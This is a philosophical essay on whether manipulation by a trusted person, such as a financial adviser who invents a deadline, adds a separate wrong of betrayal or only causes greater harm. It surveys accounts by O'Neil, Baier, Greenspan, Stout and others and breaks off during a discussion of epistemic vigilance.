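# Whether manipulation by a trusted party is a separate wrong or only a greater harm

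## The question and the ideas it depends on

Manipulation is influencing what someone thinks, feels or does through trickery or pressure instead of good reasons. Manipulating a friend, patient or client who trusts you often seems worse than manipulating a stranger, and there is a dispute about why. One possibility is that the trusted manipulator commits a further wrong, betrayal. Another is that trust makes the manipulation more likely to work and more damaging when it does.

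In one case, a financial adviser who has looked after a client's savings for ten years falsely tells her that a fund closes to new investors at midnight, so she has to decide now. He doesn't mention that the fund pays him a commission, and she signs. In another, a man on a train tells the same lie about the same fund to a passenger he has just met. He stands to earn the same commission, and she signs too. The adviser's conduct tends to look worse. Perhaps he did something to his client that the man on the train didn't do to the passenger. Or perhaps the client, after ten years, was just less likely to check and had more money at stake.

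### Manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes among the main models one that treats it as trickery and another that treats it as pressure. On the trickery model, a manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation or a bad reason presented as a good one. Iago does this to Othello. The model doesn't easily explain why a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is being manipulative, since the parent knows what is going on.

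Nagging fits the pressure model, in which a manipulator makes refusing worse for the other person without coercing them. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early example in 1986, where a physician makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient, still unconvinced, takes it to stay on good terms. But this model has trouble explaining quiet deception. Several philosophers have therefore settled for defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure, the definition given above. It leaves open what the two have in common, and some writers doubt that any definition will cover every case.

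The false deadline is a convenient example because it counts as manipulation under both models, since it plants a false belief and puts the target under time pressure. A stranger can also use it as easily as an adviser can. The physician's displeasure only affects someone who already cares about the relationship, so a comparison using that example would change the tactic as well as the level of trust.

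Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong all things considered. The usual counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A more common view is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Marcia Baron holds the weaker view that there is a presumption against manipulation. Some settings cancel the presumption altogether, such as a game that involves misdirection, and where it stands, something weightier can still override it. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, though he counts as manipulation a lot of harmless behavior that smooths social life. On nearly any of these views, both men in the pair acted wrongly, because earning a commission doesn't outweigh the objection to manipulation, and selling investments isn't a game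 of bluff that the client or the passenger agreed to play. The difference between the two men's acts still needs explaining.

### Trust and reliance

Much of the modern philosophy of trust starts from the distinction between trust and mere reliance that Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, relied on him without trusting him. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, much less betrayed them. According to Baier, trust also involves depending on the other person's goodwill. Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves may go on buying there because they count on the security guards, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. They still rely on others but no longer trust them. Her first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's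 possible but not expected ill will".

Two further points in her account apply to the adviser and the man on the train. The first is that a person usually trusts someone *with* something. The second is that strangers trust each other constantly. Travellers ask strangers for directions, and they fall asleep on trains assuming that the people in the next seats won't take advantage. So the passenger does trust the man opposite not to rob her while she dozes, but she hasn't put her savings in his care, as the client has with the adviser. The two cases therefore differ in whether the victim trusts the manipulator in the very matter he manipulates her about. That fits a natural definition of betrayal of trust, on which a person betrays someone by failing them in the very matter in which he knows they trust him.

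In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier (1991) puts more weight on discretion. She holds that to trust people is to let them decide how best to advance one's welfare in some matter, and to wait a while before asking them to account for what they did. This is a good description of what the client has been doing for ten years.

Most later philosophers keep the distinction between trust and reliance but disagree about what separates them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* summarises their shared view in Katherine Hawley's words: trust is reliance "plus some extra factor". Goodwill is a doubtful candidate for that factor, because we seem able to trust strangers without presuming any goodwill towards us, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Richard Holton proposes instead that trusting someone means treating them as a responsible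 person and being ready to feel betrayed by them. For Margaret Urban Walker, the extra factor is an expectation about how the other person *should* act, in addition to a prediction of how they will.

Hawley argues that commitment distinguishes trust from mere reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who habitually brings too much lunch and whose leftovers you eat. If one day there are none, you have no complaint. But if the two of you had planned to eat together and the colleague had described the menu, it would be reasonable to feel betrayed. Kelsall, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, rejects the shared assumption that trust is a form of reliance.

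The adviser is an easy case for almost everyone in this debate. His client counts on his goodwill, he has committed to looking after her money, and she is entitled to expect him to keep that commitment. For present purposes, to trust someone is to rely on them while also expecting them to honour an obligation or show goodwill, so that failure brings resentment as well as disappointment. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", and she counted firms and government bodies among them. The definition does not settle harder cases, such as whether a user's dependence on an AI assistant (a conversational system that people use for advice, information or tasks) is trust in this sense or something closer to the neighbours' reliance on Kant.

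Trust also affects epistemic vigilance, the checks people apply to what others tell them, such as asking whether the speaker is honest and competent. Sperber, Clément and colleagues introduced the term in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010).

### Harm and wronging

A harm is a setback to someone's interests. To wrong someone is to violate an obligation owed to that particular person. Harms and wrongs often occur together, but either can occur alone. A baker who opens a better shop across the road from an existing bakery may ruin that bakery without violating any obligation to its owner.

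Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, illustrates a wrong without harm with a case from Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, a man lets himself into your home with tools that don't damage the lock and naps in your bed. He brings a hairnet and lint-free pajamas and leaves everything clean. You are no worse off, but he has clearly wronged you. One explanation Healey sketches, following Rahul Kumar's reading of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is that people's interests in things like privacy support legitimate expectations about how others will act. On this view, anyone who violates such an expectation wrongs you, even if your interests aren't harmed on that occasion.

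A client whose fund happens to double can therefore still have a complaint against her adviser. The passenger can have one too, so harmless wronging doesn't by itself distinguish the two men. They might differ in the kind of obligation they violated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Special Obligations* contrasts natural duties, which we owe to everyone, with special obligations, which we owe only to some people, such as friends or those we have made promises to. Both men plausibly had a natural duty not to trick people into buying things, but only the adviser had a special obligation to look after this client's savings.

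### Three views of the difference

*What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988) describes two models of how a special relationship might change what one person owes another. The relationship may magnify a duty that already exists. For example, it is wrong to let anyone starve, and especially wrong to let one's own kin starve. The relationship may also multiply duties by creating new ones. Goodin had no duty at all to let a certain man live in a room of his house until they signed a lease.

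On the *separate-wrong view*, the adviser commits two wrongs against his client in a single act, manipulation and betrayal, while the man on the train commits only manipulation.

On the *greater-harm view*, trust matters morally only through its effects. The client checks less because she trusts the adviser, she may hand over a larger sum, and she may find it hard to rely on anyone's advice afterwards. Without those differences, the two men's acts would be equally wrong. Someone can hold this view without thinking that manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few if any defences of that position, since manipulating people for their own benefit still seems objectionable. A defender of the greater-harm view can accept that both men wronged their targets equally, and hold only that any further difference is due to harm.

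On the *graver-wrong view*, the adviser commits one wrong, manipulation, and his relationship to the client makes it more serious in itself. This view requires wrongness to come in degrees, an idea that Hurka (2019) defends and examines in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*. Other things equal, a person who does something more seriously wrong should feel more guilt, is more to blame and can deserve more punishment. Patricia Greenspan's account of manipulation fits this view. She suggests that immoral manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and those terms vary with the relationship. If so, the relationship is already part of what makes manipulation wrong, and the adviser could be breaking stricter terms than the man on the train.

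Suppose the fund doubles, nobody ever finds out about the false deadline, and neither woman is worse off in any way. Someone who still judges the adviser's conduct to be worse has some reason to doubt the greater-harm view, although its defender can reply that the risk of harm may have been higher for the client. The judgment doesn't show that the adviser committed a second wrong, because the graver-wrong view, which is easy to overlook, would explain it just as well by treating the conduct as a single, weightier wrong.

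Even if greater harm doesn't explain why manipulation by a trusted party is worse, one needs evidence that the betrayal is wrong independently of the manipulation to conclude that there are two wrongs. An adviser who gossips about a client's finances betrays her without manipulating her, which is a start. It would be stronger evidence if the client in the original case had two separate complaints, so that she could reasonably forgive the adviser's lie and still hold his disloyalty against him.

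Healey's criticism of a theory of David Owens's gives a reason to be careful about counting wrongs. On that theory, a surgeon who operates without consent typically commits two wrongs. One is grounded in the patient's interest in having the say over what counts as wronging him, and the other in ordinary interests such as avoiding injury. Healey finds this "doubling of wrongs" implausible. He argues that, on Owens's theory, a patient who freely consented to an operation could still complain that he hadn't *chosen* it, and that this complaint seems mistaken. But his objection applies to one particular way of finding two wrongs in one act. In a footnote he allows that a surgeon could wrong a consenting patient by violating a fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that the law imposes on people such as trustees and lawyers. The footnote gives some support to the separate-wrong view, but a defender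 of that view still has to explain what the client's second complaint is.

Defenders of the graver-wrong view also have to explain why trust tightens the duty not to manipulate instead of loosening it. Goodin points out that special relationships don't always magnify duties. A state may conscript its own citizens, or dam a river to the disadvantage of those living downstream, when it may not do the same to foreigners. Something similar seems true of friends, who can nag each other about doctor's appointments in ways that would be outrageous from a stranger. Goodin also says that the magnifying and multiplying models are compatible, so the adviser could have committed both a graver manipulation and a betrayal.

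### What can count as evidence

Imagined cases separate these views most directly, because a philosopher can stipulate that the harm is equal and then ask whether the moral difference remains. Owens even says that, for purposes of analysis, the central cases of a wrong are the rare ones in which no harm makes it worse. Healey thinks our concern with such wrongs comes mainly from the ordinary, harmful cases. If he is right, a reader told that the client lost nothing may still react as though she had lost something.

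Law is less tidy, but it reflects the judgments of more people. Goodin uses legal principles as a rough guide to settled moral ones. He prefers customary law to statutes and treaties because a small group can write a statute on the spur of the moment, while custom reflects what a great many people have judged over a long time. This makes custom useful for what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. He concedes that law and morality match imperfectly. Lawmakers also care about deterrence and what a claimant can prove, so they might have practical reasons to create a separate legal claim for betrayal even if it were not a separate moral wrong.

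Psychologists can test the factual premises of the greater-harm view, for instance that people check a trusted adviser's claims less carefully. They can also record moral judgments by describing both men to a few hundred people, holding the losses fixed, and asking who acted worse. Sperber and colleagues separate the descriptive question of how people come to accept what others tell them from the normative question of when the resulting beliefs amount to knowledge. They also note the view that people's actual practices are probably reasonable and so give some indication of what the norm should be. By the same reasoning, a widely shared judgment that the adviser acted worse would be some evidence that he did. But even if every participant agreed, they might be responding to a loss they had imagined, or they might be wrong. Inferring what is wrong from what people condemn requires a moral premise,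 which no experiment can supply by itself.

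## Philosophical arguments that betrayal is a separate wrong

If the adviser committed a separate wrong, his client should have a second complaint besides having been tricked, one that the passenger on the train has only weakly or not at all. People seem to make such a complaint when they say "But I trusted you." In *Betraying Trust* (2017), Collin O'Neil tries to identify this complaint and argues in detail that betraying someone's trust is a wrong of its own.

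Since Baier, most philosophers writing on this subject have tried to explain why people who trust others are liable to *feel* betrayed. Describing the truster's state of mind is mostly enough to explain this. If Andy believes Sara owes him something, he will naturally resent it when she doesn't deliver. But Andy could be mistaken about what she owes him, and then he would feel betrayed although Sara hadn't betrayed him. O'Neil wants to explain how one person's trust could change what another person owes them, which is harder.

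### Five conditions

He begins with what an obligation would have to be like for its breach to count as a betrayal of trust:

1. *Special.* Only the trusted person can have the obligation, and he owes it only to the person who trusts him.
2. *Specific.* It is an obligation to do the very thing he is trusted to do. If you trust a friend to pick you up and she sends a taxi, she may have protected your interests perfectly well and still have betrayed your trust.
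3. *Exclusive.* It covers nothing else. If you trust her to pick you up but don't trust her around your wallet, she doesn't betray your trust by emptying it.
4. *Trust-based.* It would not exist without the trust. "You never trusted me" is always a defence against this particular charge.
5. *Knowledge-based.* Nobody can betray trust that he doesn't know about.

The third condition may look odd, since emptying a friend's wallet is both theft and disloyal. O'Neil claims only that it doesn't betray the friend's *trust* if that trust didn't cover the wallet. The fourth condition fits a remark in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy about people who monitor others so closely that the others have no chance to prove themselves, since people who do this have no trust to betray.

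The ordinary concept of betrayal leaves open whether a betrayal can be the only wrong someone commits. O'Neil calls an obligation first-order if a person can breach it without breaching an obligation of another kind. A promise to water a neighbour's plants normally creates a first-order obligation. A second-order obligation is an obligation to respect another existing obligation. For example, if you promise someone that you won't steal from her, breaking the promise also violates her property rights. Friendship involves both kinds, because friends owe each other time and support that they don't owe to strangers, and it is also disloyal to do to a friend what would be wrong to do to anyone.

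### Sara, Andy and the mice

Andy has signed up for a conference. If nobody feeds his laboratory mice while he is away, they will die, which will set his dissertation back by at least two years. Sara finds out that he is relying on her to feed them, though she isn't the lab's animal technician and has done nothing to encourage him.

Sara may well have to do something, but only because of the general duty to help people. The obligation isn't special, because Jonathan, who also knows about the situation and could help just as easily, may have to do something too. Nor is it specific, because Sara could meet it by finding someone else to feed the mice, or by warning Andy while he can still make other plans.

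Now suppose that Andy expects Sara to do it out of concern or affection for him, which O'Neil calls goodwill trust. Perhaps he would like to be friends with her, and it would hurt him to learn that she doesn't care. Only Sara can show him her affection, and a polite warning that she isn't coming might not show enough of it, so an obligation to meet *this* need could be both special and specific. But there doesn't seem to be any such obligation, because wanting someone's affection doesn't make them owe it to you.

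The argument looks more promising if Sara invites Andy's trust. In a version that O'Neil adapts from David Owens, she tells Andy that she plans to come in and feed the mice, that she reserves the right to change her mind, and that she almost certainly won't. If Andy goes to the conference because of this, she has to go to more trouble for him than Jonathan does, but she still doesn't wrong him if she changes her mind and tells him in time. If she promises outright, she has to feed the mice. But that obligation can't come from Andy's trust, because she would have it even if he accepted her promise while privately expecting her to forget.

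A richer kind of trust, in which Andy regards Sara as *owing* it to him to feed the mice, does not seem to create an obligation either. Either she already owed it to him before he trusted her, or he is mistaken, and it is hard to see how his mistake could put her under an obligation.

O'Neil concludes that the obligation created by trust must be second-order, meaning an obligation to respect another obligation. Suppose Sara has promised to feed the mice and Andy trusts her to keep her promise. If his trust gives her a further obligation to respect the promise, then she betrays his trust whenever she breaks the promise, even if she warns him in time that she won't come. This account correctly identifies what the further obligation requires, but it doesn't yet explain why Andy's trust should create it.

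### Trust as an honour

O'Neil first considers whether trust is a kind of gift. Parents sometimes leave an irresponsible teenager in charge of the house in the hope that this will make the teenager more responsible, even though they don't expect it to go well. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. The parents take a risk for the teenager's benefit, so it would be ungrateful of the teenager to wrong them. But gratitude for a gift rules out every way of wronging the giver. If Andy trusted Sara therapeutically about the mice, it would be ungrateful of her to borrow his car without asking, even though he had never trusted her about the car. So the obligation isn't exclusive to what he trusted her with. Therapeutic trust is also unusual, and people can plainly betray ordinary trust too.

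In the usual sort of trust, the truster expects the other person to come through. O'Neil thinks this expectation normally honours the trusted person. Andy honours Sara if he thinks she has an obligation to him and expects her to respect it because he believes she is reliably disposed to do so. She only has to be reliable enough that her success wouldn't be luck. In an example O'Neil borrows from Jason D'Cruz, parents expect their babysitter to do a good job only because her friends probably won't stop by, so their expectation doesn't honour her.

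Nobody has to repay an honour, but a person who values it properly will try to live up to it. O'Neil gives the example of an employer who hires someone because he thinks highly of her talents. If she knows that he never thought much of her work ethic, she can slack off without failing to appreciate his good opinion of her talents. Similarly, Sara lives up to Andy's trust about the mice by feeding them. If she stole from him, she would wrong him, but she wouldn't be repudiating the good opinion he showed by trusting her with the mice. This obligation therefore passes the test that the gift account failed, and O'Neil argues that it also meets the other four conditions.

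On this account, the complaint "I trusted you" is about an insult. The betrayer has treated your good opinion of him as something he needn't live up to. Taking great pains to hide what he did doesn't lessen the insult, because it only shows that he wanted to keep your good opinion.

It follows that anyone who betrays trust also breaches some other obligation. This might look like a weakness in an argument for a separate wrong, but it also helps O'Neil answer the worry that people could put others under obligations just by trusting them. Trust isn't always welcome, and Sara can't decline Andy's, but it doesn't require her to do anything she didn't already owe him. Andy also can't impose the obligation at will, because people can't simply decide to believe that someone is trustworthy.

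### The adviser's prior obligation

Either the adviser's natural duty not to trick people or his special obligation to this client can serve as the prior obligation. She presumably trusted him to respect both, and after ten years he almost certainly knew that. So on O'Neil's account he betrayed her trust as well as manipulating her.

It is less clear whether the man on the train betrays the passenger. O'Neil thinks that strangers can betray trust. If you leave your luggage with a stranger at an airport, and he knows that you trust him with it, he can betray you by stealing it. The difficulty is usually the knowledge condition, because someone who doesn't check up on you may think you are reliably honest, or may just think the situation doesn't call for checking. Friends can often tell which it is from past dealings, but O'Neil says that strangers may be unable to know unless there is some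 obvious temptation and the truster expects the other person to resist it. The passenger hasn't heard about the commission, so she may not have considered whether the man is honest, and he can't tell whether she has. But if she had said, "I know people get cheated like this, but you seem honest," he would have betrayed her too. The two betrayals would then differ only in degree, since O'Neil holds that the honour is greater the more reliable you take someone to be.

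A stranger consequence follows from treating obligations as constraints on how people deliberate, as O'Neil does, following Owens. Sara could wrong Andy by giving weight to the inconvenience of coming in to feed the mice, even if she decides to feed them anyway. By the same reasoning, an adviser who seriously considers lying to a client for a commission, and then doesn't because he might get caught, has already failed to respect his obligation. He has presumably betrayed her trust, even though he told her the truth and she made money. This seems rather strict, but anyone who accepts it has an example of betrayal without manipulation or harm.

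O'Neil agrees with defenders of the greater-harm view that trust can make a wrong worse through its effects. For example, someone who trusts a person not to steal her laptop may not back up her work, so she loses more if that person steals it. But he denies that trust matters only through its effects, because "I trusted you" still makes sense when the truster lost nothing by trusting and was never at risk of doing so. He argues much more briefly against what amounts to the graver-wrong view. He says we wouldn't be content to describe wronging a friend as a more serious version of wronging a stranger, because we also think of it as disloyal, and that the same is true of trust. But someone who holds the graver-wrong view might be content with that description, since "disloyal" could just be our word for the wrongs that friendship makes worse.

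O'Neil does give some content to the client's second complaint. Suppose the adviser apologises for the lie and gives the money back. The client might accept both and still feel that he hasn't acknowledged how he treated her good opinion of him. If that reaction makes sense, there is some reason to count two wrongs, and Healey's objection to doubling wrongs has less force here than in Owens's surgeon case.

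The argument depends on the manipulator having breached some obligation. The false midnight deadline is a lie, so the original case meets this condition. But an adviser could manipulate a client without lying. Suppose he books the meeting for the end of a long day, keeps mentioning a neighbour who retired at fifty, and lets the client get flustered. The fund is as good as any other he could have recommended, and he discloses his commission in the paperwork. If there is a duty not to manipulate people, he has breached it and betrayed her trust. If manipulation isn't in itself a wrong, as the philosopher Sophie Gibert argues, and he has breached no other duty, then the client was wrong about what he owed her, and on O'Neil's account he hasn't betrayed her, though she would feel betrayed.

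So O'Neil's kind of betrayal can't be what makes manipulation wrong in the first place. A defender of the separate-wrong view could reply that an adviser's job includes an obligation to advise people straightforwardly, whatever may be true of manipulation in general. That seems right, but only for relationships that come with such an obligation, and trust between two acquaintances might not create one.

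The account gives a more welcome result when manipulation is justified. Suppose a man's friend tricks him into giving up his car keys to stop him driving drunk. O'Neil thinks that someone doesn't honour you by expecting you to respect an obligation when doing so would be unjustified. So if the man expected his friend to be honest with him even if that meant letting him drive, his expectation didn't honour the friend, and the friend didn't betray him.

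### Betraying trust and abusing it

The adviser also used the client's trust, since she believed in the deadline because he was the one who told her about it. In a 2012 article on lying, O'Neil distinguished betraying trust from abusing it. You betray someone's trust when you fail to do what they trust you to do, and you abuse it, roughly, when you exploit it to deceive them. He traced both wrongs to what gratitude for trust requires, but held that each violates a different requirement.

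The distinction between betraying trust and abusing it is useful for comparing tactics. If the client trusts her adviser not to deceive her, he betrays that trust whether he lies about the deadline or arranges for his phone to ring every few minutes so that she concludes that other people are rushing to buy. Betrayal therefore doesn't explain why the lie might be worse. Abuse might, because only the lie works through her trust in his word. O'Neil thinks that all deceit by communication works this way, so outright lies are not special.

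Philosophers disagree about whether lying abuses trust more than misleading does. Jackson (1993), in *On the morality of deception*, argues that lying to patients abuses their trust, while other ways of intentionally deceiving them need not. Rees (2014), in *Better lie!*, argues that misleading someone is generally worse than lying to them because it exploits a greater trust. A liar relies on you to accept what he asserts, while someone who misleads you by implication also relies on you to work out what he must have meant. Suppose the adviser had glanced at the clock and said, "I wouldn't leave this until tomorrow." On Jackson's view, this might be better than the lie. Rees would generally count it as worse, and O'Neil would count it as the same kind of abuse.

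A manipulator abuses trust when he uses it to get his way. But this doesn't distinguish the adviser very clearly from the man on the train, who also needed the passenger to take his word for something. The adviser just had more trust to use. Betrayal also covers manipulation by pressure, which often doesn't rely on trust. An adviser who sulks whenever his client hesitates isn't exploiting her belief in his honesty, but he has betrayed her if she trusted him to let her make up her own mind and he owed her that.

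A person may also abuse someone's trust without betraying it. Suppose a woman trusts her accountant with her tax return and nothing else, and he does it perfectly every year. He lets a friend who sells worthless funds mention his name to her, knowing that her regard for him will extend to the friend. He has done everything she trusted him to do, but he has still used her trust against her.

### Manipulation as a breach of trust already

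In O'Neil's account, betrayal has to be added to a prior wrong. Greenspan (2003) leaves less room for an addition because she thinks manipulation typically violates trust already. In her view, when manipulation is wrong, it is because it sets "unfair terms of social exchange", a bit like price-fixing. People rely on one another's reactions to judge what their options are worth. A manipulator rigs those reactions and so takes more than a fair share of power over someone else's choice. In one of her examples, a boss presents every unpleasant task as an alternative to something even worse that he could have assigned, so his employees have to treat him as a benefactor. They may see exactly what he is doing, but they can't discuss it openly.

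Greenspan says that manipulation violates trust "more so in some relationships than others", so her account fits the graver-wrong view. If she is right, "he manipulated me" and "he betrayed my trust" could describe the same complaint, and the client's complaint would be more serious than the passenger's.

Her account also helps explain why closeness sometimes makes manipulation *less* objectionable, which is a difficulty for that view. A friend may cheer you up by steering your attention to the good parts of your life, and a teacher may feign uncritical enthusiasm for a subject to get students interested. Greenspan thinks this is acceptable because we give people in these roles some licence to influence us this way. The licence has limits. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can withstand the sirens, but they would still betray him if they mutinied while he was tied up.

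But Greenspan doesn't explain the wrong of manipulation entirely in terms of trust. She describes a colleague who gets your approval for things by approaching you, visibly agitated, just before a class. After a while you catch on and stop agreeing to anything on the spot. You presumably no longer trust him in these matters, but Greenspan thinks he still violates your autonomy if he manages to make you agitated too. If manipulation can be wrong when there is no trust left to violate, it is natural to see a violation of trust as something extra. Greenspan treats the violations of autonomy and trust as parts of a single unfairness, but her examples are equally consistent with counting them as two wrongs.

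### Trust that someone has invited

Friedrich and Southwood (2011), in *Promises and Trust*, use betrayal to explain what is wrong with breaking a promise. When you make a promise, they argue, you invite someone to trust you to do something that matters to them. Once they accept the invitation, or at least don't reject it, you owe it to them not to betray that trust. Their main example is Albert, who has been unfaithful to his wife Berta and promises never to do it again. If he later decides to have another affair, telling her in advance doesn't honour the trust he invited.

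This would strengthen the separate-wrong view. If the adviser invited his client to trust him to put her interests first, he wronged her by betraying that trust, whether or not manipulation is wrong in general. He may never have invited her trust explicitly. Friedrich and Southwood leave open whether to count the implicit ways people, such as lovers, encourage each other's trust. If those count, ten years of attentive service probably does too.

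They also distinguish two kinds of trust. Anyone who tells you something invites *epistemic* trust, which is confidence that they are in a position to know. A promise invites *practical* trust, which is faith in someone's character regarding something they are going to do. The man on the train asked the passenger to believe a claim about a fund. The adviser asked the same of his client, but over the years he had also invited her to count on how he would treat her.

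O'Neil objects that an obligation like Albert's doesn't depend on trust. In one version of the story, Berta says she isn't convinced but will give Albert one last chance. Friedrich and Southwood think he is then fully bound by his promise, which seems right. But if Berta never believed he would be faithful, it is hard to see how another affair would betray her trust. Friedrich and Southwood suggest that she might trust him in some sense that doesn't require belief, or that she has accepted his invitation without trusting him yet. On the second suggestion, his next affair would break a promise, but O'Neil wouldn't call it a betrayal of trust.

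### Whether a betrayer has to be disloyal

Stout (2022), in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, denies that every breach of trust is a betrayal. He notes that Baier said only that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and complains that most later philosophers have ignored the second possibility. In his main example, a gang of bank robbers relies on its getaway driver to steal a fast car. She lets the gang down if she fails to bring one, but betrays it if she tells the police about the plan. Suppose instead that a passer-by assures the gang that he will keep quiet, then goes to the police. He has breached its trust and ruined the robbery just as thoroughly, but Stout thinks the passer-by hasn't betrayed anyone, because he was never a member of the gang. Stout argues that betrayal is a breach of *loyalty*, and that loyalty involves being on someone's side against others.

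Stout says that experts can breach the trust placed in them without betraying anyone. Whether the adviser betrayed his client depends on what he did. If he recommended a poor fund out of carelessness, he only let her down. In the original case, the fund was paying him a commission. If his relationship with her included a commitment to put her interests before those of sellers, he broke it by siding with the fund. On this account, the commission is part of what makes the manipulation a betrayal, as well as being his motive.

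Suppose instead that he earns no commission and invents the deadline only to get his client to start the pension she has put off for years. He hasn't taken anyone's side against her, so on Stout's account he has breached her trust without betraying her. On O'Neil's account he has betrayed her if it was wrong to lie to her for her own good.

Some of this disagreement is about the word "betrayal". O'Neil also recognises betrayals of loyalty and breaches of fiduciary duty, and claims only that betraying trust is a further wrong of the same general kind. If the adviser wronged his client a second time, it doesn't matter much what we call it. But Stout's examples create a problem for O'Neil, who appeals to our sense that betrayal is a special kind of insult. A goalkeeper doesn't feel specially insulted when a defender fails to cover the near post, nor does a journal editor when an author misses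 a deadline. O'Neil could reply that a defender who tries and fails hasn't dismissed the goalkeeper's good opinion of him. That is harder to say of the author if he didn't bother to meet the deadline, though the editor may never have expected much of him, in which case there was no honour for him to live up to.

### Con artists

In *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, Cogley discusses Bernie Madoff, who ran the world's largest Ponzi scheme. Madoff mixed business with his social life and entertained clients on his fishing boat. Cogley mainly wants to explain why Madoff didn't *trust* his victims, although he relied on their goodwill. He argues that trusting someone involves believing that they owe you their goodwill because of a relationship between you, and that Madoff knew his victims owed him nothing.

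Madoff's clients trusted him and felt betrayed. Cogley thinks that feeling betrayed means feeling angry, sad or disgusted that an important relationship has ruptured, and that the clients felt this way because they saw Madoff as a friend as well as their investment adviser. By contrast, a customer whose dry cleaner tears her shirt is normally just angry, unless the two have become friendly over the years.

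According to Cogley, a person only has to *believe* that such a relationship exists in order to trust. This explains the clients' feelings but doesn't show that Madoff betrayed them, since there may never have been a real friendship to violate. O'Neil's account better supports the claim that he did. Madoff had an obligation not to defraud people, and he knowingly depended on his clients expecting him to respect it because they thought he was honest. Stout can perhaps also count Madoff as a betrayer, because he counts double agents as betrayers and they too only pretend to be on your side. If these verdicts are right, the man on the train could have put himself in much the same position as the adviser by spending a few hours befriending the passenger before mentioning the fund.

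### Whether a child or a desperate patient honours anyone

The honour account is least convincing about people who trust without much discernment. A father might tell his four-year-old daughter that her mother left because she was naughty, so that she will stop asking to visit. She trusts him completely, and this seems a terrible betrayal. But it isn't clear that she honours him in O'Neil's sense, which would require her to think that he has an obligation to her and would respect it even if circumstances were a little different. Even if she does think this, she might think it of nearly any adult who was kind to her, and then the honour wouldn't be worth much. Friedrich and Southwood's account doesn't help with infants, because they hold that infants can't accept an invitation to trust.

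A desperate patient raises a different problem. She may put herself in a doctor's hands because there is nobody else left to try, without thinking well of him. Stout gives the example of a climber who grabs his partner's hand because there is nothing else to hold, although he doesn't trust the partner to keep a grip. Stout says the climber *is trusting* his partner despite lacking the attitude of trust, and says the same of Jesus, who kept Judas as an apostle while knowing that Judas would betray him. O'Neil requires an expectation of trustworthiness, so none of these cases would involve the right kind of trust to betray. And if the patient does talk herself into believing in the doctor because the alternative is unbearable, he could reasonably take her belief as a sign of fear rather than a tribute.

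O'Neil could say that the father and the doctor commit other kinds of betrayal. He notes that even a distrusting patient can be the victim of a fiduciary betrayal, and parents surely have obligations too. Cogley counts parenting among the relationships in which one person owes another goodwill because the other is relying on them. That would explain why the father owes his daughter goodwill even if she doesn't think highly of him.

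This is plausible, but it would mean that some of the worst cases of manipulating a trusting person are bad mostly for reasons other than betrayal of trust. That makes it tempting to say the same about the adviser.

### Whether ingratitude is serious enough

Betrayals can end marriages and lifelong friendships. O'Neil explains the betrayal of trust as a failure of gratitude, but that doesn't seem to account for how serious betrayal can be, because most ingratitude, such as not writing a thank-you note, is fairly minor.

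O'Neil could answer that he doesn't mean gratitude in the everyday sense. According to Segal (2025) in *Gratitude for What We Are Owed*, we tend to feel gratitude when others benefit us out of good will. The client trusted her adviser because he seemed reliable, not out of good will towards him, and O'Neil insists that her trust would not honour him if she could have chosen to give it. So O'Neil defines gratitude broadly, as the virtue of properly valuing benefits of any kind, including honours. On this definition, we can't use the thank-you note to judge how serious it is to fail to live up to someone's trust, and we need some other way to judge it.

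O'Neil doesn't give a scale for the insult, but he says that you honour someone more the more reliable you think they are, so betraying greater trust is presumably a greater insult. This fits the common thought that betrayal is worst when it comes from the last person you would have suspected. The insult might also depend on what the person was trusted to do. It seems worse to disregard someone's confidence that you won't defraud her than her confidence that you will feed some mice. But a defender of the graver-wrong view can reply that this is only because fraud is worse than leaving mice unfed.

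It also seems odd to base the client's complaint on what she did *for* the adviser. She would probably say that he knew she was counting on him and tricked her anyway, and she might not think of her trust as an honour. O'Neil's argument doesn't require her to, since people can recognise an insult without a theory of what makes it one. Still, the honour seems to be a small part of what would upset her.

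O'Neil's best reply may be that a betrayal of trust, taken by itself, often isn't very serious. When a husband has a long affair, most of the wrong may lie in the broken vow, the disloyalty and the pain he causes, with the insult to his wife's good opinion of him as a real but smaller wrong. This is consistent with O'Neil's argument. But if the same is true of the adviser, he committed two wrongs, and the betrayal of trust may account for only a little of the difference between him and the man on the train.

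## Philosophical arguments that trust adds no separate wrong

Defenders of the greater-harm view leave out the insult that O'Neil describes. They say the adviser differs from the man on the train only in that trust made the adviser's lie more likely to work and more harmful when it did. Nearly everyone agrees that trust can have these effects, so the disagreement is about whether they explain the whole difference.

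### How people check what others tell them

Sperber and colleagues describe the checks that trust relaxes. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, so if honest mistakes were the only danger, we could do quite well by believing whatever we heard. The bigger danger is that other people, whose interests differ from ours, can sometimes gain by misleading us. Sperber and colleagues argue that communication would stop being worthwhile for listeners who had no defence against this. They therefore claim that people have mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, which must have evolved alongside the ability to communicate.

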